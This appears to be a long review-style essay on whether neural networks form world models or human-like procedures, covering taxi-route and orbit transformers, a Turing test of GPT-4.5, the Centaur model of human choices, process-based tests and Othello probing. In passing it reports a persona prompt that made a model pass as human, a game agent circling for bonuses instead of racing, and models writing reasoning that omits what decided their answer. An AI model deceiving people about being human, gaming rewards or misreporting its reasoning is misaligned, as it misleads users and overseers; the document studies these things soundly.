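A system can choose legal moves almost every time without keeping track of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs deep, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal choice in more than 99% of positions because the columns are so rarely full.

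The researchers looked for the same weakness in transformers that give driving directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and turned them into routes on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed the start, the destination and then the turns, such as north or southeast. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. On new pairs of places, the first network gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

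As with the Othello networks, the researchers checked whether each network treated different routes alike when they led to the same situation, meaning the same intersection with the same destination. The network trained on shortest routes did so in only 10% of cases, and the one trained on random walks in 50%. The random-walk network did much better at telling different situations apart, scoring 99% and 100% on two measures, while the shortest-route network scored 35% and 20%.

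The researchers then drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. They used real streets wherever they could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct directions at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors can't explain the network's impossible streets.

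This mattered when the networks had to handle detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk network handled detours best, even though it implied an impossible map, and still gave valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. Its training routes covered far more of the city and included turns that a driver on the shortest route never makes, so detours were less unfamiliar to it. It seems to have learned a good deal about where it was without combining this into one consistent map.

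### Orbits without forces

Kepler found in the seventeenth century that each planet moves in an ellipse, which was enough to predict its position. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls the planet towards the sun and is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to many problems that don't involve ellipses. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

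Their method tests how a trained network generalizes from a few examples of a new task. In one example, a walker starts at the left end of a line of five squares. The walks "right" and "right, right, left" both end on the second square. The researchers gave each square a 0 or a 1 at random, trained the network a little further on 100 walks labeled with the number of their final square, and checked whether it gave the same number to other walks that ended on the same square. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 and an older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78. Before this extra training, both networks' top predictions for the next step had always been legal.

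For the orbits, they trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system. It predicted the force at the other points poorly.

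They repeated this with 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. A planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the network could not have worked out the mass from the positions. The researchers therefore included the true force at two moments from each test system. The program still found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simpler method that received the true positions, velocities and masses yielded Newton's law every time.

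This is strong evidence that the network had no general concept of force that it could apply to a new task. It is weaker evidence about how the network predicted positions, because further training shows what a network learns easily but doesn't reveal every step of what it already does. The original training also didn't require forces, since an astronomer can predict positions without them by extending Kepler's ellipses.

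In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure largely to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more similar than those of distant ones, and it never fully learned the intervals' order. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal activity, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate.

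Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. The method a network learned depended on how many past positions it received as input. Given a long record, it fitted an ellipse to the positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. Given only the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's force.

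Recent positions are enough because of a standard approximation:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the acceleration towards the sun is 1/*r*², and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.980, −0.199) at the last recording and is now at (1, 0), so the acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives the next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Fitting an ellipse to a long enough record would give the same position.

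This undermines any general claim that transformers can't learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits. It also clearly illustrates the problem with inferring workings from behaviour, because networks of the same type that make the same kind of prediction can use different methods. A fairly small change in their input determines whether they use Kepler's method or Newton's.

### Would people pass the same tests?

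A machine's failure shows a difference from people only if people would do better under the same conditions. The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks researchers often neglect this. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) compares this to earlier research on apes, in which children sat on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers behind a plastic screen. Buckner calls the underlying bias *anthropofabulation*, the tendency to judge other creatures or machines by an exaggerated idea of what humans can do.

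Buckner discusses meaningless patterns that networks confidently label as familiar objects. People find these labels absurd, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list, while people can say that a pattern looks like nothing in particular. When experimenters made people choose from a list too, those people could often guess the network's label. Buckner also discusses a network that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Human players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues for a similar reason, and nobody concludes that they don't understand the game.

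People also take shortcuts with language. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment with the sentence "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic." When asked, some readers said that Jerry played the violin, although the sentence doesn't say so. The online workers in their own study also had an advantage over BERT, because the researchers discarded the answers of 105 of the 200 participants for getting at least one very simple check question wrong. The average of 76% comes from the other 95.

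Buckner's argument is a good reason to test people alongside machines, but it doesn't account for every difference between them. Discarding careless participants could raise the workers' average, but it doesn't explain why their errors were balanced while BERT's were almost all of one kind. Buckner sets language aside and does not claim to establish a deep similarity between networks and human minds. The studies of taxi routes and orbits are more open to Buckner's objection, because they compare networks with the true map and the true law. Few people could draw an accurate map of Manhattan, and fewer still could calculate the force on a planet from its position. Those studies therefore show how networks differ from a correct model, but not how they differ from us.

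The choice of tests also introduces bias. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests that most current models do badly on, and McCoy and colleagues looked for tasks on which GPT-4 would make mistakes. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but someone who uses only tests that machines fail will overestimate how much machines differ from people. Using only school exams leads to the opposite error.

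A system may also have an ability that it doesn't use on a particular test. Psychologists call the ability *competence* and what the system does on the test *performance*. BERT probably had the information it needed to tell who paid whom, since other researchers had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, but its training on the inference task did little to make it use that information. Critics of Centaur, the model trained on people's choices in experiments, have altered its instructions to test whether its successes also depend on ignoring what it reads. The distinction is important, but a defender who blames every failure on performance can protect any claim from refutation. Buckner warns that people can interpret competence to suit their conclusions. To show that a system has an unused ability, we need other evidence of it, such as better results after a small change to the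 task or signs in the system's internal activity.

One system can contain both a shortcut and a real model. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognize objects faster in their usual surroundings, so people use the background as a cue too. But people can still recognize a cow on a beach because they also use other information. The networks that failed to do so apparently had too little of it. A partial model may also be good enough for the training task. Some Othello networks, for example, reconstruct a board wrongly but still predict its legal moves correctly. In cases like these, the question of whether a system uses only surface statistics has no yes-or-no answer, but we can ask which distinctions it draws and in which situations it relies on them.

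### What a pass or a failure establishes

If people reliably pass a test that a system reliably fails under the same conditions, the two differ somewhere in how they get from the input to the answer. The difference might be large, or it might be as minor as how the system receives its data, which was much of the trouble with the orbits. Failure on one kind of case doesn't show that the system and people have nothing in common in how they handle other kinds.

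A pass counts against the particular shortcuts that would have failed. Suppose that before a test you think there is a 60% chance that a system uses some shortcut, a 10% chance that it uses the procedure people use, and a 30% chance that it uses a different but equally sound procedure. Shortcuts pass your test 5% of the time, and sound procedures always pass. If the system passes, the probability that it works as people do becomes

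0.1 ÷ (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.23

That is more than twice what it was, so the test was worth running. But the probability of the different sound procedure has also more than doubled, to about 0.70. Both sound procedures always pass tests of this type, so the odds between them stay at one to three. Further tests can therefore eliminate the shortcuts, but they cannot raise the probability of the human procedure above 0.25.

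Better tests of generalization have the same limit. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (Ito, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) proposes training systems on some algebra problems and testing them on others that combine the same numbers and operations in new ways. Researchers could then increase the difficulty by measurable amounts, for example by requiring more steps in a row. This would make shortcuts much easier to detect. But Ito and colleagues point out that different sequences of operations can compute the same expression. For instance, *x*(*y* + *z*) always equals *xy* + *xz*, but the first takes one multiplication and the second takes two. As with the two adders, we can't tell from right answers alone which one a system calculated, but we might be able to tell from its speed or its mistakes.

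## Comparing how people and models arrive at an answer

Language models can now pass the Turing test, the best-known test based only on output. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators exchange typed messages with a person and an AI system simultaneously for up to five minutes. Each interrogator then tried to identify the person. Psychology students and paid online workers played 1,023 of these games.

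GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, won 73% of its games, where a win meant that the interrogator picked it over the real person as the human. It was given a *persona prompt*, instructions to play a character, in this case a quiet 19-year-old who liked video games, knew little about the world, never ended a sentence with a full stop and usually replied in fewer than five words. With a plainer prompt, which told it to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. ELIZA, the program from the 1960s, won 23%, in some cases because interrogators didn't think a modern AI would be so rude.

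GPT-4.5's score of 73% is too high for its behaviour to have matched people's. If its replies had followed the same distribution as people's, interrogators could not have told them apart, and it would have won about half its games. Its messages must have differed from the real participants' in ways that interrogators mistook for signs of a person.

The same network, with the same weights, won twice as often when a persona prompt gave it instructions on punctuation and personality. Jones and Bergen argue that style can't be the whole explanation, because to win a game the model had to seem more human than an actual person. That seems right, since a model that talked nonsense would have lost whatever its style. But once both conversations made sense, style seems to have counted for a lot. Interrogators cited linguistic style more than any other reason for their verdicts. They made small talk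 in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did either.

The games were also short, with a median of eight messages. At a few words per reply, a whole game might contain fewer than the roughly 140 words that Shieber's universe-sized lookup table could cover. GPT-4.5 is far too small to be such a table, but an interrogator has little chance of exposing a shortcut in eight messages, let alone of distinguishing one sound procedure from another, which usually takes psychologists hundreds of controlled choices.

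### A model trained on people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur on such choices, as they report in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Their data came from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. They rewrote each person's session as text, with the instructions first and then every choice and its result. They then added a small set of weights to Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and trained the added weights to predict the choices, ignoring errors in predicting the rest of the text.

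Centaur's developers tested it on sessions from people it had not been trained on, measuring how much probability it gave to each choice a person actually made. The scores correspond to a typical probability of 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama without the extra training, and 57% for models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, note that this comparison puts the specialized models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately.

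Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that differed from its training data. It was trained on people's choices in a game about spaceships searching for treasure, and it predicted people's choices well in a version about magic carpets. Its training data included choices between two slot machines and among more than three, and it also predicted choices well when there were exactly three. It predicted people's answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although none of its training experiments involved logical reasoning.

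Binz and colleagues also looked at response times, a process measure that provides evidence of how a person reached an answer. People take longer when they are torn between options, so the researchers used the spread of Centaur's probabilities to predict how long people would take. These predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 75% using Llama's probabilities. (An earlier version, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), reported 58% and 40% without putting the times on a logarithmic scale.) Centaur itself doesn't slow down when a choice is difficult. It runs the same layers for every token, and the researchers convert its uncertainty into seconds. The result shows that Centaur's probabilities contain information about which choices people find hard, but not that Centaur finds those choices hard itself.

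Binz and colleagues call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition, but they leave the task of turning it into a unified theory to future research. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a commentary on Centaur, says they originally called it the first true unified model of human cognition and toned this down on publication. The commentary describes Centaur as a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition." Binz and colleagues expected resistance, and in their conclusion they recall an old fear that researchers defending established approaches would meet any unified model with an "attack of the killer bees."

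### Changing the words

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the description of the experiment it is given. They used the four tasks where it had predicted people best. In one condition, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of choices and results. In another, they deleted everything except the list of keys that a person had pressed. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text said.

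Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of them when it had only the list of keys. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. In *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding told Live Science that an overprepared student can similarly learn to guess the answers without understanding the material.

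The bare list of keys is the most revealing condition. If Centaur can beat a psychological model without being given any information about what the choices meant, then beating that model is poor evidence that Centaur has worked out the task. The other two conditions are less damaging. In one task, people decided whether to plant trees, and a person could probably work out the task from the record of how many points each decision earned or would have earned. Centaur is also meant to predict what a participant did, so if the text says that someone must always press J and then shows them pressing other keys, Centaur should predict that they will keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of the three conditions, so it was using some of the information they removed.

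A different approach is to change a word or two that matters and leave the rest of the text intact. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, slightly altered thirty moral scenarios from earlier research. For example, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "cut the beard off of a local elder to shave him." They asked 374 people and four language models to rate how ethical the original or altered actions were, from −4 to 4.

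| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

People's average rating of the beard-cutter rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Someone who saw only the first column of correlations would think all four models judged these actions almost exactly as people do.

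The case against Centaur is less clear than the case against GPT-4o-mini. Centaur's ratings of the two versions were more alike than people's (a correlation of 0.83, against 0.54), but this difference was not statistically significant after Schröder and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. A separate analysis did find that the new wording affected people and Centaur differently. Some of the new scenarios are very strange, such as closing an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. Centaur did about as well as Llama, so its training on ten million choices seems to have made little difference here. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the experiment doesn't show how a current model would respond to these scenarios.

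### Predicting a choice and making one

Centaur's main test gave it an important advantage by showing it everything the person had done so far before each prediction. Suppose someone is choosing between two slot machines, A and B. A pays out more often for the first fifty turns, and then B does. The person chooses A for 55 turns, notices the change, and chooses B for the remaining 45. A rule that always predicts the person's previous choice gets 98 of the last 99 choices right, even though it can't learn anything. If the rule has to play by itself, it stays with whichever machine it picks first.

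Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices and their results back into the text. In a game like this one, it changed machines less reliably than Llama without the extra training, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. Yet it had predicted a simulated learner's next choices better than Llama had. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players must work out a hidden rule for matching cards, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one.

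Centaur's developers had run a similar check and reached a more favourable conclusion. They used the *horizon task*, in which people choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one free choice or six. Centaur won about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, against 52.8) and deliberately explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more choices left.

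These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a player can explore the right amount on average but at the wrong times. The timing of exploration is more informative about process, since psychologists designed the task to reveal it. Someone who explores more when there is time to benefit must be taking the remaining time into account, while many strategies could produce the same average score.

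Centaur can also outperform the people it is meant to imitate. Science (2025) reported that critics had found it recalling more digits than people can and giving superhuman reaction times. This is easy to explain if Centaur doesn't do the task the way a participant would. People forget digits because their memory is limited, but a transformer has the whole list in its input, so to behave like a person it has to calculate which digits someone would have forgotten.

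### One task or 160?

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, argue from this that Centaur isn't a general model of cognition. They imagine a demon, named after Zenon Pylyshyn, that can see what procedure an agent follows in any experiment. The demon compares Centaur's 160 experiments in all 12,720 possible pairs and finds no difference in procedure. In every experiment, Centaur receives a string of tokens, passes it once through the network, and produces the next token. Each time, it is reading a story about somebody in an experiment and guessing how the story continues. Orr and colleagues conclude that such models may get better at predicting behaviour without getting any closer to a unified theory of cognition.

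They are right that predicting a participant is different from being one. But their demon doesn't look closely enough to show that Centaur does the same thing in every experiment. An office computer goes through the same cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions whether it plays chess or prepares payslips, but it uses different algorithms for the two. "Pass the tokens through the network" is about as general a description as that cycle. Described that generally, a human volunteer also does the same thing in all 160 experiments, because each one involves looking at a screen and pressing a key. The calculations inside the network could still differ from one experiment to the next, and some might resemble what people do.

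### When other models fit equally well

If very different systems can predict people's choices equally well, we can't tell from the accuracy of their predictions which of them works as people do. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* using the *two-step task*, the game with the spaceships. A player chooses a ship, which usually flies to a particular planet, and then makes a second choice there. Psychologists use the game to distinguish people who plan using what they know about the ships from people who repeat whichever choices were rewarded last time.

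Da Pelo and colleagues gave five language models other than Centaur a description of the task to consult, but did not train them on people's choices. The models came close to Centaur's reported score for predicting people's decisions, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues regard it as a fallacy to explain an AI system's output with a theory of how people do the task just because its output matches people's.

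The researchers' conclusion is sound, although their experiment is small, with 300 human decisions. When they couldn't read the models' probabilities directly, they estimated them by asking each question 150 times, at a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time. This method is poorly suited to distinguishing a probability of 60% from one of 90%.

Binz and colleagues, who developed Centaur, provide a cleaner example of the same point. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. Suppose the best expert likes only product A, while two weaker experts like only product B. Counting the positive ratings favours B, but trusting the best expert favours A. The researchers used Centaur's predictions to find where simpler models went wrong, and arrived at a short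 formula that takes a weighted average of these two rules. On a standard measure of fit where lower is better, the formula scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's 72.5.

A one-line formula predicted these choices as well as a network with 70 billion weights. For anyone who wants a theory of how people choose, this is a good argument for using Centaur as a tool, and a partial reply to critics who say that Centaur explains nothing. But we can't tell from the scores whether Centaur calculates anything like the formula when it reads this experiment, or whether people do.

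Da Pelo and colleagues propose a scoring system that gives internal mechanisms more weight:

plausibility = 0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × performance

*Structure* closely approximates the share of mechanisms in a chosen psychological theory that the system has, weighted by importance. *Generality* is the range of abilities the system covers. *Performance* measures how closely it matches people's accuracy, errors and response times. A system that behaved like a person in every respect but had none of the mechanisms would score about 0.5.

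This makes it impossible to get a high score through imitation alone, but the researcher must already know which mechanisms the system has and must choose a theory of how people do the task. If that theory is wrong, systems will score higher for having mechanisms that people don't have.

### The Process Turing Test

The studies of Centaur use process measures on a few tasks at a time. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) use them on thirty tasks, in what they call a Process Turing Test. The tasks are mostly standard ones from psychology, shortened to less than a minute each. They include remembering digits, mentally rotating shapes, gambling with decks of cards and naming the colour of a word's ink. For each task, the researchers recorded one measure of success and several of how the person or machine did the task.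 In the gambling task, for instance, they recorded how often a player stayed with a deck after winning and left it after losing.

One study compared 97 people with 150 runs by AI agents, 50 each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents saw screenshots of the same web pages as the people and replied with an action, such as where to click. On 13 of the 30 tasks, the difference in success between people and agents was not statistically significant. One of these tasks was a CAPTCHA that asks users to click on every picture of some object. People and agents were equally accurate at it, but they clicked on the pictures in different orders.

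Rmus and colleagues then trained classifiers on each task to tell people from agents. They report the classifiers' performance as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen person as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. On the 13 tasks where people and agents did equally well, the average AUC was 0.55 for classifiers that used the measure of task success and 0.88 for those that used the process measures.

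The difference is large, though the comparison slightly favors process measures. A classifier had only one number per task for success, but often had several for process. Some of the process measures are also just more detailed reports of output, such as separate accuracy scores for easy and hard items, so part of the gap may come from having more detail about the answers. But that can't explain results like the order of clicks, and even the more detailed reports are useful because they show which mistakes a system makes as well as how many.

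The researchers also measured how far each system was from people on the process measures. Their unit is the standard deviation, so a distance of 1 means that the average person and the average run differ by about as much as people typically vary. Centaur works only with text, so they included it on just three tasks:

| | Choosing when to stop gathering information | Gambling | Card sorting | Average |
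|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.65 |

On average, Centaur was much closer to people than the agents were. A classifier trained on these three tasks classified 44% of Centaur's runs as human, compared with 8% of GPT-5's and none of the other two agents'. Training on people's choices therefore seems to make a model proceed more as people do, even though those choices are outputs. But the effect isn't uniform. Claude was closer to people than Centaur was at card sorting, where Centaur had also done badly in the study by Namazova and colleagues. A basic language model with only 1.5 billion weights averaged 0.86, closer to people than any of the three agents, though this doesn't show that the smallest model thinks most like a person. Training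 the models directly on the process measures narrowed the gap further, but most of this gain disappeared on other tasks.

The differences between the agents and people are also hard to interpret, because nobody had trained the agents to imitate people on these tasks. In their published prompts, Rmus and colleagues asked the agents to find a red circle, for example, or to choose between some money now and more later, but not to do it as a person would. GPT-4.5 doubled its success in the Turing test when it had a character to play, and these agents had none. The study therefore shows that, by default, three capable systems don't do these tasks the way people do, but it doesn't show how well they could imitate people.

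Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that sells ways to verify that an online user is a person, so they have a commercial interest in finding differences that output doesn't reveal. Two of the authors, Rmus and Griffiths, helped develop Centaur.

### Imitating the process

Process measures are still measures of behaviour, so a system can imitate them too. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, the language model could have been identified by how quickly it wrote short messages. The researchers therefore delayed each reply by one second, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character in it, 0.03 seconds for each character in the message it answered, and a random pause to suggest thought. A 20-character reply to a 50-character message took 1 + 6 + 1.5 = 8.5 seconds, plus the pause. The reply times therefore reflected the researchers' formula.

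The counting adder's manufacturer could likewise make it wait one second for each column and occasionally print a sum that is ten too low. It would then have the speed and mistakes of a device that adds column by column, but it would still add by counting.

But imitating many such measures at once is difficult. If developers train a system to match people on five of them, those five, like the message "carry the 1", lose their value as evidence, but a sixth measure they didn't train it on can still be informative. This is why it matters that the models trained on process measures did so much worse on other tasks. Rmus and colleagues suggest continually generating new tasks so that imitators never have a fixed target.

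Richardson and colleagues propose tests that would be harder to prepare for. One checks whether people and machines change their approach when given new information halfway through a task. Another checks whether they notice that a problem makes no sense as stated. Both would reveal more than a final answer does, but they are fairly coarse, since two systems can change their approach for different reasons.

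Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text seems to be the most direct evidence available of how they reach their answers, and some researchers treat its length as the equivalent of a person's response time, assuming that harder problems need more steps. But Shah and colleagues warn that a model can write a justification for an answer it has already reached, or leave out what determined the answer. In some cases, researchers have found information about the answer in a network's internal activity before the model has written any reasoning. They could not have learned this from the text, even by comparing it closely with what people write.

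## Reading an algorithm out of a network

Researchers often start with a game because looking for something inside a network is easier when they know what might be there. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, but a written record of the game lists only the squares played.

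In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used such records to test whether a language model learns only surface statistics or forms a model of the process behind the text. They trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty, and it was given no information about the board, the colours or the rules. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that the model wasn't memorizing games, they trained another copy without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the error rate was still 0.02%.

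These rates cover only the network's top choice. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the network gave to illegal moves rose during the game, reaching about 7% by the 58th move.

### Reading the board with a probe

For each move, every layer of the network holds 512 numbers. Li and colleagues paired these numbers with the true state of a square (black, white or empty) in many positions, and trained a probe to predict the state from the numbers. They then tested the probe on positions it had not seen. Always guessing "empty" would have been wrong 47% of the time.

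The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each possible state and picks the state with the largest sum. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer. A nonlinear probe, a small network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. On an untrained copy of the transformer, a nonlinear probe was wrong about 25% of the time.

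On its own, a good probe score is weak evidence that the network represents the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board. The network has to keep some record of the moves, and a powerful enough probe could apply the rules of Othello to that record. The probe's poor result on the untrained copy makes this less likely, since that copy also preserves information about the moves. But training might have put the moves into a form the probe could use more easily, without producing a representation of the board.

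The network may also contain information that it doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. Similarly, a probe could find the carry in the counting device that had a separate column adder only to write its messages.

### Changing the board

Li and colleagues changed the board to find out whether the network used it. Suppose a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one. Black can legally move to the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be illegal unless it trapped a white disc in another direction.

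The researchers made this sort of change inside the network by adjusting the numbers for the latest move until the probe's reading for one square changed. They then let the network finish its calculation, repeating the adjustment at each later layer because the network otherwise used unaltered information and partly restored the original board. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing.

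In 1,000 test cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 with the network unchanged. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

The unreachable boards are particularly good evidence that the network didn't rely only on surface statistics. No sequence of legal moves leads to these boards, so the network can't have learned from its training games which moves usually follow them. Its predictions still changed as the rules of Othello require. The network must therefore have internal states that represent the squares, and its predictions must depend on those states.

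The format of those states was simpler than Li and colleagues thought. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75%. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe for black would have to combine the square's state with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum.

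Nanda and colleagues could then flip a disc by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity at each layer. Flipping a disc gave an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one gave 0.02. Their result largely removes the worry that the probe itself was computing the board, because a weighted sum is too simple to work out which discs have changed colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retests both probes against the accuracy possible without working out any captures. The linear probe for black and white falls below that level, but the probe for "mine" and "yours" achieves 92% of the possible improvement over it.

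People would naturally describe a board in terms of black and white, and researchers who searched the network for those categories initially concluded that its format was complicated. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting our own categories onto a network. The network has the same information as a person who can see the board clearly, but organizes it differently.

### A board made of local rules

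Someone following a game from its written record would probably update the board after every move. The network can't do this because it has only eight layers, and a chain of 59 updates would need about one layer per move. It has to compute the current board from the whole record in a few steps.

It seems to do so partly with a large collection of local rules. Each layer contains many small units called neurons, which respond to particular patterns in their input. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, found by earlier researchers, that follows a rule of this kind: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, count B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs." The rule is often right, but it can be wrong, since the move to A4 might have trapped discs along a diagonal instead. It also covers only one part of the board, whereas a person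 would use a single rule about trapped lines everywhere.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by trying to predict each neuron's activity from a short series of questions about the board. This worked fairly well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. They then switched off the neurons that responded to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. For moves to squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore describe real causes of the network's behaviour, but in most cases something else kept the move fairly probable.

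Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network has a second way to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. There are fewer empty squares by then, and more of them are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions in this part of the game, so the network seems to use both.

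Some researchers say the network has a world model, and others say it has a bag of heuristics. These descriptions are compatible, since many unreliable local rules can together produce an accurate representation of the board. At a coarse grain, the network shares some functional organization with a person keeping track of a game, because both have a state for each square and use these states to find legal moves. At a finer grain, they update the squares in very different ways.

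Later work suggests that the coarser finding is robust. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends it to seven types of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could be used to edit the board in a variant nearly as well as the variant's own probe. In another experiment, the two games had the same rules but used different tokens for the squares. The probes for the two games at first seemed unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After the researchers rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity was 0.98.

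But random sets rotated to fit each other also had a similarity of 0.68. A flexible enough comparison can show a good deal of similarity between unrelated sets, so the 0.98 means little without this baseline.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Editing one square tests whether a particular state matters. To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers use *causal abstraction*. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. There are at least two ways to do this:

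- Add *x* and *y* first: *x*, *y* → *S*, then *S*, *z* → answer
- Add *y* and *z* first: *y*, *z* → *T*, then *x*, *T* → answer

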